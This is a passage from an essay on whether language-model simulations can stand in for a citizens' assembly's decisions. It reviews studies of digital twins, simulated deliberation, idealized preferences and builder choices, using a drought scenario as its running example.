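The last row, participants' own consistency, is a useful benchmark because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Some studies divide the model's accuracy by this figure, and an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported 85 per cent on that basis. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent by the same method. It is more informative to measure how far a model closes the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and participants' own consistency. Interviews and surveys together closed two-thirds of that gap, which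 is a real gain, while demographic details alone closed almost none of it.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test using digital twins, a kind of digital representative built from detailed information about one real person. The team started with a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic choices. In earlier work, twins built from these data had predicted answers to held-out questions with 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent of the retest figure. Peng and colleagues brought 1,784 of the same people back for 19 new studies, with GPT-4.1 answering as each person's twin. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a particular job.

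They scored accuracy by distance, so an answer one point off on a scale of 1 to 7 scored 83 per cent. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers on each outcome. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means the twins' answers were no help in predicting who would answer higher.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
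|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The 500 answers helped distinguish between people but hardly brought the predictions closer to their actual answers. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated, and they varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average of all the twins' answers estimated the average human answer about as accurately as a survey of ten people would, so a city that can phone ten assembly members would do as well by asking them.

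These results look much worse than Park and colleagues' because the questions were different. The General Social Survey covers lasting attitudes, and the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new material. Park and colleagues also had little success when they moved from attitudes to behaviour. In the games, which tested generosity, trust and cooperation, the error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for predictions from interviews and surveys, 0.27 for predictions from demographic details alone, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

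A failed pump at 2 a.m. is a new situation in which people have to share something scarce, so the results from the twins and the games are a better guide than the 72.8 per cent figure to how well a stand-in would do.

### Changes through discussion

In many simulated discussions, agents often appear to change their minds. Jang and colleagues tested whether the discussion causes these changes. They had six agents, each a language model playing one persona, discuss a policy question, with three starting on each side. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds, after reading everything said so far. By the end, 41 to 50 per cent of agents had changed sides, depending on the model.

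The researchers then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent saw only its own earlier remarks. This time, 39 to 44 per cent changed sides, and the rooms' final counts were nearly the same as before. In five of the six models, the average count differed by less than half an agent out of six. When GPT-6-sol's agents considered whether to put the environment before the economy, an average of 5.7 out of six favoured the environment at the end, whether or not they could see one another's remarks. Other agents' arguments had a small but detectable effect in individual rooms, mostly on the only question that had seriously divided the personas.

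A one-line reminder of their starting position, given in the first round, almost stopped agents from changing sides. Among GPT-6-sol agents, the share who switched fell from 48 per cent to zero. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated discussions in which nobody changed sides at least as highly for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as those in which many did. An engineer reading a thoughtful simulated debate therefore could not tell whether it had affected the result.

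Jang and colleagues also compared the six models with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed its members before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from records of people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then talked in groups of six.

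| Support for resuming construction | At first | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
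| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, and all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. The models did not lack the answer. When the researchers asked them directly, without a persona, all six correctly recalled that the panel had recommended resuming. Someone who had simply repeated the first survey's result would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, whereas the closest model missed it by 10.1. (That shortcut would have failed in the British and Pennsylvanian polls, where discussion reversed majorities.)

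The percentages in the table leave out undecided people, who made up 35.8 per cent of the real panel at first and 3.3 per cent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 per cent. The table's percentages therefore look stable even though about a third of the panel took a side. When the agents could reserve judgment, the share that did so also varied widely between models, from 11 to 67 per cent at the start and from 0 to 27 per cent at the end.

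In a further test, the researchers showed agents the same argument against their position but changed its stated source. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 75 per cent switched sides when the argument had no source, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. When it was labelled as the agent's own argument from its last turn, 93 per cent switched.

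This study has several limits. The Shin-Kori agents' profiles contained only age, sex, province, occupation and party, and in the main test the models were not given the respondents' answers to the first survey. Three rounds of two to four sentences are a poor substitute for three days with experts and moderators. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons before answering might respond more to other people's arguments. Finally, the study covers only one poll, and because the organisers had not released individual answers from the later surveys, the researchers could compare only totals.

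Telling the agents how their real counterparts had first answered moved five of the six final results to a majority for resuming. This improvement came mainly from agents taking whichever side they were told, so the simulation was largely copying the first survey.

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) advises political parties on when a simulated focus group is acceptable. It recommends always using a human group to study how people form opinions by talking to one another, because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. A simulation may be enough for comparing draft messages in low-risk internal work. Riskier decisions require models with a firmer basis in data about real voters, and the riskiest require a check with real people. The paper bases its argument on other studies' findings,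 not a new accuracy test, but the Shin-Kori results support its caution about discussion.

An experiment with real people gives a more favourable picture of language models, although it measures how talking to them changes opinions, not how well they predict verdicts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. About three-quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and the researchers compared people's opinions before and after.

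Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the policy conversations. There was no such link in the control group. But the polls had brought participants' views closer together, while views were slightly more spread out after the policy conversations, though the difference in spread between the policy and travel groups was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations.

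This experiment measures influence rather than prediction, because people reported their own changed opinions and no model had to forecast them. A model could be an excellent discussion partner and still fail to predict how a person would answer afterwards. The result suggests that a fair part of what moves people in a deliberative poll is information and argument, which a model can supply. Testing prediction would mean asking the models to forecast the 65 changes without any participants.

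### What better models and richer data could fix

Richer data are the more promising remedy for flattening. When Park and colleagues replaced demographic details with interviews and surveys, most of the distortions they measured shrank by about half:

| Measure | Demographic details | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
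| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The second row describes simulated people whose opinions fit their political label too neatly. Richer data made them less predictable, as real people are, and also reduced the uneven errors between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for wealthier, better educated or politically moderate people. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gaps by income and education became no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency, and the predictions had almost no overall lean to the left or right. For a vote count, that lack of lean may matter more than any gain in individual accuracy.

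Collecting the data is affordable for a small assembly. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, which would come to $6,000 for 100 members. Shorter interviews would give nearly the same accuracy, which fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted four-fifths of each transcript.

Newer models alone have not brought the same improvement. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, GPT-6-sol was no closer to the public than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Peng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.23. Training a model for the task helps more. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights are public, on other participants' data, and its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0 to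 75.2 per cent. But the training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so a city could use this method to estimate the remaining votes when half the assembly has voted, but not to predict a decision about a failed pump before anyone has voted.

It is still unclear whether interviews would improve simulated discussion, because Park and colleagues did not simulate discussion and Jang and colleagues had no interviews. The last row of the table gives reason for caution, since even with rich data the simulated people reacted almost five times as strongly to experimental treatments as real people did. The Shin-Kori agents also overreacted. One model's agents moved 28 points after reading two short summaries, while the real panel moved 2.3 points after its presentations and study materials.

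Simulated people tend to choose more rationally than real ones, a problem researchers call hyper-rationality. Neither richer data nor extra training corrected it. In Park and colleagues' games, simulations using interviews and surveys stayed as close to the most profitable choices as simulations using demographic details. After training, the simulated players made the opposite error and contributed too much to the group. Peng and colleagues' twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. More capable models could make this worse, since they can correctly answer even more questions that the person they imitate would get wrong.

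## Which group is predicted: the real one or an improved one

Researchers can score a prediction only against a decision that people have made or will make. When a group has never considered a case, the builder first has to choose which hypothetical decision to predict. That choice exposes stand-ins to a serious charge:

1. The group has not decided this case.
2. What it would decide depends on how much its members know, how long they have, which options are on the agenda and who attends.
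3. Somebody has to fix those conditions before a model can predict anything.
4. Fixing them according to what would make the decision better is idealization.
5. So the predictor serves an improved group instead of the real one.

If the argument works, a city that installs such a system takes its orders from an assembly that has never met.

### One assembly, three verdicts

Suppose the drought system has only two options when the pump fails, "industry first" and "households first". These invented figures show how the 100 members would vote under three sets of conditions:

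| When the members vote | Support for "industry first" | Who loses water |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight, by phone | 52% | Industry |
| After an expert briefing | 45% | Households |
| After the briefing and a day's discussion | 58% | Industry |

Perhaps the engineers at the briefing explain that the industrial district makes the city's chlorine, which alarms enough members to change the majority. During the discussion, a member who works at the plant mentions that the city holds four days' stock, and the majority switches back. The vote before the briefing then matches the vote after the discussion, but the vote between them doesn't, so more information doesn't necessarily move opinion steadily towards the final verdict. Even if a model could predict all three votes, someone would still have to decide which one the system should follow.

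Attendance can have the same effect. If the phone call doesn't reach ten supporters of "industry first" and two opponents, "households first" wins by 46 to 42. The agenda matters too. In the earlier example, adding "equal cuts" to the list produced a different winner under each of three counting rules.

The conditions don't always matter. If support were 80 per cent tonight, 71 after the briefing and 84 after discussion, the system would close the same valves whichever vote the builder chose to predict. The charge is therefore strongest for close questions and for questions that members know little about. It is weaker where an existing decision nearly covers the case. If the assembly has resolved that essential services should lose water last, the system can spare a hospital without predicting how a meeting would vote.

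### When the same meeting could end differently

Even with every condition fixed, there may not be a single answer. If the assembly held the same meeting twice, different people might speak first or sit together, and a close vote might go the other way.

The first deliberative poll gives some idea of how much discussions vary. In April 1994, 301 people from across Britain met in Manchester for a weekend to discuss crime, mostly in twenty small groups. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, measured whether each group's average opinion moved towards or away from the neutral midpoint of the scale. All twenty groups moved towards it on police powers and resources, and all twenty moved away from it on tackling the social causes of crime. On self-protection, which included neighbourhood watch schemes, fourteen moved towards it and six moved away. All the groups had the same briefing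 booklet and heard the same experts, so complete repeats of the event might vary more.

If the assembly's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, "industry first" has about a 66 per cent chance of winning in the phone vote, 16 per cent after the briefing and 95 per cent after discussion. The correct answer to "what would the assembly decide?" is therefore a probability that depends on the conditions.

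This limits how accurate any model can be. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong about the winner of the phone vote about one time in three. Always acting on the more likely result also changes who bears the losses. Over thirty similar nights, the real assembly would cut industry about twenty times and households about ten times, whereas the system would cut industry all thirty times. Choosing at random in the same proportions would restore the balance, but the system would then match the assembly on only 55 per cent of nights.

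### Predicting the improved group on purpose

Some writers want a powerful AI to predict what an improved group would want, rather than the real one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a future superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would then act where these wishes agreed.

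In the simplest case, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky argued that in one sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky graded such extrapolations by their distance from the person's actual decision. The person would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once someone explained it, but would agree with a medium-distance one only after a long education and much argument. A long-distance one would be incomprehensible to the present person. Predicting how the assembly would vote if told about the chlorine plant is a short extrapolation, while predicting how its members would vote after years of studying water engineering is a much longer one.

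Even a perfect forecast of the assembly's vote might not settle the matter under this proposal, because agreement between improved wishes depends on how strong and clear they are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about.

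Yudkowsky used "spread" to mean unpredictability in what a person would want. If spread and inconsistency became too great, an early version of the AI was supposed to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. This precaution wouldn't work for the drought system, because the pressure falls while it waits.

In his own paper, Yudkowsky warned builders that people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for others' good. He thought an AI would need different precautions. His proposal was only a starting point, which could be replaced with a better method based on humanity's improved wishes, but he acknowledged that the programmers would choose that starting point.

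Deliberative polls apply a milder version of the idea to real people. Luskin and colleagues said theirs offered "some glimpse of a hypothetical public". They wanted to make participants "more like ideal citizens", at least on the topic under discussion.

They partly succeeded. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and support for harsher punishment fell. Knowledge of British politics in general did not improve over the weekend. Support for the death penalty barely changed overall, but 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time. Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in later polls.

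### Estimating informed opinion from survey data

Political scientists have also tried to estimate informed opinion without giving anyone more information. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels did this for the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. The method compares well-informed and less-informed voters who are otherwise similar, as Bartels later explained in *The Irrational Electorate*, an article in The Wilson Quarterly. If 60 per cent of poorly informed retired women in the South vote for the president, but only 45 per cent of well-informed ones do, the method gives every retired woman in the South a 45 per cent chance of voting for the president.

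Bartels found that voters' probabilities of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average from what they would have been if the voters had been fully informed. Much of this difference cancelled out across the electorate. But sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better, which could be enough to decide a close election.

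Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions and found that gaps in knowledge could make the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. His book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* describes how some scholars define people's interests as the preferences they would have if they were fully informed. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge's definition also includes what people would learn by living with the consequences of each choice, which no assembly could know before it decides.

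These estimates are easy to produce, but they depend on the questionable assumption that well-informed people differ from their neighbours only in knowledge. The well-informed may also care more about equality, or less about tradition, and those differences may be part of the reason they follow politics. If so, the method gives all retired women in the South the values of those who follow politics closely, as well as their information. A city that used it on the drought assembly could be predicting the votes of the members who already read the water utility's reports.

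### The bargain that ideal negotiators would reach

Contractualists hold that when people's values conflict, the right arrangement is one that everybody affected would agree to under suitable conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) take the ideal to be the deal that rational negotiators would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Since nobody can work that out in most real cases, they want AI systems to choose among approximations that take fewer resources. The system could get the real people to negotiate, simulate the negotiation, or apply a rule from earlier negotiations.

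In the version they set out mathematically, the system chooses the method *m* that maximises:

E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method. E is the expected value, used because the gains are uncertain. ∏ multiplies the gains together, which favours arrangements that leave nobody with a very small gain.

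Suppose that, in the drought, having no agreement means that pressure falls everywhere, and that the two sides would gain the following amounts from each plan:

| Plan | Households' gain | Industry's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry first | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Equal cuts | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Households first | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The ideal bargain is equal cuts, even if a majority of the assembly would vote for "industry first" over either alternative. If a simulated negotiation would find that bargain but lose 2 units for each minute it takes, it does better than a ready-made rule of "industry first" only if it finishes in less than four minutes.

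Levine and colleagues tested language models on 240 short cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In half of them, the best result for everyone required breaking a common rule. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost perfect in both halves but wrote the longest answers. Models that followed rules wrote much less but did badly when the rule had to be broken. Models prompted to choose a method first did well and wrote less than those that always simulated a negotiation.

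Because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, the experiment shows that models can reproduce the researchers' view of what ideal negotiators would accept, which might differ from what any real group would accept. Levine and colleagues also thought that actual bargaining was especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. The pump failure is such a situation, but there is no time to bargain.

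One of their examples is easier to accept because it involves real consent. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour affected by a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to the noise. An AI that understood the rule's purpose could justify an exception without imagining what improved neighbours would say, because the actual ones had already agreed.

### Why follow a better-informed version?

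Philosophers have long debated the theory that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want. Connie Rosati objected that absorbing all that information might change someone so much that the actual person would have no reason to accept that version's judgment. If Gita, a member of the assembly, spent years studying every water system in the world, she might become someone her present self would not recognize.

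David Sobel doubted that anyone could fairly assess all the options from a single point of view, because living one way of life can prevent a person from appreciating another. For example, someone who has gone a week without tap water can no longer judge the risk as someone who has always had it would. A fully informed assembly member would somehow have to judge it from both points of view.

David Enoch asked why anyone should idealize. Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* points out that philosophers who ground values in people's responses usually count only some of those responses. Enoch illustrated the difficulty with a watch. Charging its battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a flat battery could make the reading wrong. If the reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, so charging the battery wouldn't correct anything.

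The same difficulty arises for the drought assembly. If there is a right way to share the water regardless of how anyone votes, briefing the members may help find it, but so might giving the decision to a panel of experts. If the assembly's vote is what makes a choice right for the city, an ill-informed vote counts as much as an informed one, and the builder needs another reason to predict the informed vote.

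Fred's case suggests a partial answer. He wanted the diamond and chose box A only because he was wrong about where it was. Correcting the mistake serves a goal he already has, without requiring a claim that diamonds are objectively worth wanting. In the same way, members who vote for "industry first" to protect household water would want to know if that choice would stop the city from disinfecting it. But this answer doesn't cover changes in how much they value jobs compared with household water.

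Facts alone don't determine those priorities, so two equally well-informed assemblies could disagree. Suppose the members hear from hospital managers in the morning and refinery workers in the afternoon, and back "industry first" by 54 to 46. If they heard the same information in the opposite order, they might reject "industry first" by 52 to 48. Asking which order the members would approve of afterwards might not help the builder choose between them, because people tend to think well of a briefing that has persuaded them. Each version of the assembly might approve of the order it heard.

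Idealization can be useful even when its exact result is unclear. If pressure is falling across the city and the members would reject doing nothing after any reasonable briefing, the system can rule out inaction without knowing which plan they would prefer.

### Conditions the group has already set

The charge assumes that whoever sets the conditions will ask what would make the decision better. A group can avoid this by setting the conditions itself in a charter. Before the summer, the drought assembly could decide that in an emergency the system should do what the members would most probably vote for after a one-hour briefing, with everyone present and no discussion. In the example, the system would then cut water to households first, because support for "industry first" is 45 per cent after the briefing. It would do this even if the builder were certain that a day's discussion would reverse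 the result.

An hour's briefing is still an improvement on a phone call at 2 a.m., but the real assembly chose that improvement. Somebody also has to write the briefing. In deliberative polls, according to Fishkin (2018), an advisory committee representing different points of view prepares the agenda and briefing materials. A charter could appoint a similar committee to prepare material on the most likely failures.

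The charter rests on an actual vote, and the members can amend it at their next meeting. A critic could reply that the members may have been badly informed when they adopted it, and ask what a wiser assembly would have written. But that question leads to another about how to define a wiser assembly, and there is no natural place to stop.

Another approach is to predict what the assembly will decide at its next scheduled meeting, seven weeks after the pump failure. The calendar and the usual procedure then determine the conditions, including who turns up, so nobody chooses those conditions for their quality. Unlike a claim about what a perfectly informed assembly would decide, this prediction can also turn out to be wrong, which gives the builder a reason to be careful.

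Hindsight is a problem at the next meeting, because by then the members will know how long the repair took, whether the chlorine ran out and what the system did. If cutting industry led to 300 layoffs, they may vote against a choice they would have supported on the night. The organisers could ask them to judge the case using only what the operators knew at 2 a.m., but people find it hard to ignore an outcome they have lived through. A builder who wants a fair test should therefore write down the exact question in advance, including the information members will receive.

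A group may also want some idealization. Few members would want the system to follow a vote that depended on a mistake about the chlorine plant. Yudkowsky's short distance suggests correcting only those factual errors that the members would readily acknowledge, which is a reasonable limit. The city can check this by explaining the correction to some of them afterwards. If they agree that they had misunderstood, the correction was modest, but if they still disagree, the system has replaced their judgment.

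The charge therefore applies to a builder who picks the conditions for their quality without asking the group, but not when the group has set the conditions itself or when the prediction is about a real meeting under its ordinary rules.

### Adding facts without changing values

A builder who wants to predict a better-informed group has to give the simulated participants new facts without changing their values. Leike raised the same difficulty about making simulated participants more intelligent.

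Virtual democracy makes the separation look easy because it keeps the facts about an option separate from a member's weights. Suppose Gita's model subtracts 2 points for every thousand homes without safe water and 1 point for every hundred jobs affected. She thinks "industry first" would affect 400 jobs and no homes, so it scores −4. "Households first" would cut off 3,000 homes and scores −6, so she prefers "industry first".

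At the briefing, she learns that cutting off the chlorine plant would leave the same 3,000 homes without safe water. "Industry first" now scores −10, and she switches her vote to "households first". When she hears about the four days' stock, the score returns to −4 and she switches back, without having changed her weights at either step.

Then a refinery worker describes what happened to his family after the last shutdown, and Gita begins to give jobs twice as much weight. "Industry first" falls to −8, and she changes her vote again. She may have learned a fact about how much harm a layoff does, or she may have come to care more about people like him. Both would appear in the model as a change in weights, so the builder has to decide whether the change counts as better information.

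The 1994 crime poll is an example of this ambiguity. Participants became more willing to risk letting guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. They had learned some facts about the courts, but experts had also asked them to imagine being unjustly accused, which many had perhaps rarely done. Luskin and colleagues thought this change of perspective might explain part of the shift.

Language models make the separation harder because they have no list of weights for a builder to hold fixed. Adding one paragraph about chlorine to a prompt could also change how a simulated member talks about jobs, fairness or the government. Some of Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans changed their views far more than real people did after reading short summaries, which suggests that the risk is serious. Their overreaction might reflect how the models handle any new text, and a builder who saw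 only the final votes could mistake it for learning.

A builder could check for unwanted changes by asking each simulated member the same questions about priorities before and after introducing the new fact. The builder could also add an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the pumping station, and see whether votes change. But these tests show only whether the simulated members stay consistent. To test whether they change as real people would, the builder would need records of real people's values before and after a briefing. The 1994 poll doesn't have these records, because Luskin and colleagues expected values to change little and asked about them only once, before the event.

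## How much of the verdict comes from whoever builds the model

A charter can set the briefing, the attendance and the voting rule, but whoever turns it into software still chooses the language model, edits the members' profiles and words the question. If one engineer does all this for the drought assembly, a critic can say that the 100 predicted votes are only that engineer's opinion of what the assembly thinks, even if the simulated members disagree convincingly.

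### Reasoning alone on behalf of others

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about whether one person could work out what a group would decide. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", where they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs. Because these people know nothing that distinguishes them from one another, they all reason alike, and Rawls accepted that one of them, picked at random, could choose for everybody. Jürgen Habermas objected that a philosopher could then work out the agreement alone. He wanted the people affected to hold an actual discussion, in which they could correct one another's accounts of what they need.

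Rawls replied in 1995 that the original position is only a way of setting out an argument. He said that citizens decide over time, by themselves and in their associations, whether the argument is good, and that a philosopher's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. That is a reasonable defence of a book, because readers can reject it before it governs anybody, but the drought system closes its valves before any member has read the simulated debate. Rawls could also let one person reason for everyone because he had removed what makes people different, whereas a model that predicts the assembly's vote has to get those differences right.

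In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), Robert Goodin argued that citizens should supplement public discussion by imagining themselves in the place of absent people, with help from novels and films. His reasons were that millions of citizens can't all talk to one another, and that even in a small meeting, listeners weigh many of the arguments in their own heads. Under his scheme, every citizen does the imagining and then casts a real vote. When a model's builder instead imagines all 100 members of a group, the same mistake about what refinery workers want can appear in every simulated member. If the members did the imagining themselves, they would probably make different mistakes, and a refinery worker among them could point those out.

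### The builder's choices, in order

The builder has to judge whose data to use, which language model to run, what to tell it about each member, how to word the prompt, how to arrange the discussion and how to count the votes.

The data limit what the simulation can show. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compared two ways of simulating attitudes to retirement. Agents with only demographic facts reproduced the simple effects of single traits, but only agents with a person's other survey answers also reproduced patterns in which three traits acted together. Even a builder with excellent data on the members relies on a language model trained on text from people who write in public and choose what to publish.

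The choice of language model can change the result substantially. Verasight, a polling firm that sells surveys of real people, compared 1,500 real respondents with simulated ones. Morris reported in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. According to Verasight, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini, so a builder can't assume the latest model is the most accurate.

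The companies that make these models influence the result too. A company first trains a base model to predict ordinary text. It then turns this into an aligned model by training it to be helpful and inoffensive, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and aligned versions of six open models. They described a person with a particular attitude, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and asked each model for that person's opinion. Base models gave a matching opinion nearly 80 per cent of the time, and aligned models about 60 per cent. Although a third of the prompts specified dislike, only 9 per cent of the aligned models' answers were negative, compared with about a third of the base models'.

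Lyman and colleagues also had the models imitate 1,322 Americans who had each chosen four words to describe each party's supporters. Real people and base models both used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, and alignment removed most of that difference. But aligned models followed instructions better and came closer to real people in how often they mentioned social groups. In the drought assembly, an aligned model might make residents sound less angry with the refineries than they are, because of ratings by people the residents have never met.

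*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) takes a less favourable view of alignment. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models tended to be more accurate on questions that divide people, while models trained to follow instructions tended to do better where people agree. A builder choosing a model on this basis would first have to guess how divided the assembly was.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that extra background information (people's actual voting histories and their answers to a related question) sometimes made GPT-5's predictions less accurate.

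Rewording a prompt can reduce one problem while worsening another. When Lyman and colleagues told aligned models not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant, the share of answers with comments from an assistant's point of view fell from about two-thirds to almost a quarter, but outright refusals became more common. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that changes that bring simulated answers closer to those of individual respondents can make the predicted spread of opinion less accurate.

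The format of the discussion and the counting rule also affect the verdict. A one-line reminder nearly eliminated side-switching among Jang and colleagues' agents, and the drought assembly's winner depended on how the city counted the rankings.

A builder may decide what counts as agreement. Polis labels its most widely supported statements "consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, the leader of a Dutch civic association, tried the platform and saw no substantive connection between the statements it had picked out. He told the anthropologist Janet Connor that "consensus" was the wrong word, and his association stopped using Polis (Connor 2026, *Computing consensus*).

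In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han criticise a more basic choice, AI researchers' preference for deliberation and panels chosen by lot. They argue that researchers favour these methods because they suit an engineer's picture of politics, in which a good procedure combines the opinions of separate individuals. That picture leaves out the parties, movements and associations through which people form opinions and compete for power. A simulation of 100 separate members does not include a campaign like the Corpus Christi petition unless the builder adds it.

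### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

Researchers call the freedom to choose among defensible methods analytic flexibility. Cummins (2025) measured its effect in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, starting with 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. One was about whether people get what they deserve, and the other about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26.

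Cummins then simulated the same people in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures (how random the output is) or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic information and three ways of presenting the questions. The correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing only the temperature produced correlations of 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18.

These errors are less serious than they look, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was 0.26, so they did almost as well as a few dozen real people. Recruiting more people would reduce the human error, but simulating more people would not make different setups agree. The seven setups that did best also gave the model little or no demographic information,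 so a good score doesn't show that a model has represented any particular people.

No setup did well on every measure. Setups that ranked people more accurately on one questionnaire tended to do slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the two questionnaires. Newer models did not do consistently better than older ones.

Cummins also reworked part of an influential 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to reproduce the relationships between Americans' political views and backgrounds. The relationships in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 other setups on 500 of the respondents, and 53 of the setups gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Depending on the setup, a researcher who tried only one could have concluded that the method worked well or hardly at all. Both experiments concerned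 survey answers, and Cummins warned against assuming that the results also apply to simulations of behaviour.

### Simulated partisans who drift towards the model's default

The choice of model also affects how opinions change in a simulated debate. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. Republican-Democrat pairs debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration with a third, "default" agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". All three rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round.

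The default agent's ratings stayed about the same, and the partisan agents' ratings moved towards them. On every topic except immigration, the default agent leaned towards the Democrats, so the Republican agents' ratings moved a long way. The drift also occurred without the default agent, even when two Republican agents talked only to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, where discussions among people who supported the same party increased polarisation.

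They then changed the model and kept the same characters. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer 100 political questions 20 times each as a Republican would, and retrained it on the 2,000 answers. The retraining took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. In new debates on climate change, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated the problem as less serious than before.

| Training | Default agent's rating of racism as a problem | Score on a general-knowledge test |
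|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Light training on Republican answers | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Heavy training on Republican answers | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| Training to prefer Republican answers to Democratic ones | 0.4 | 57.0% |

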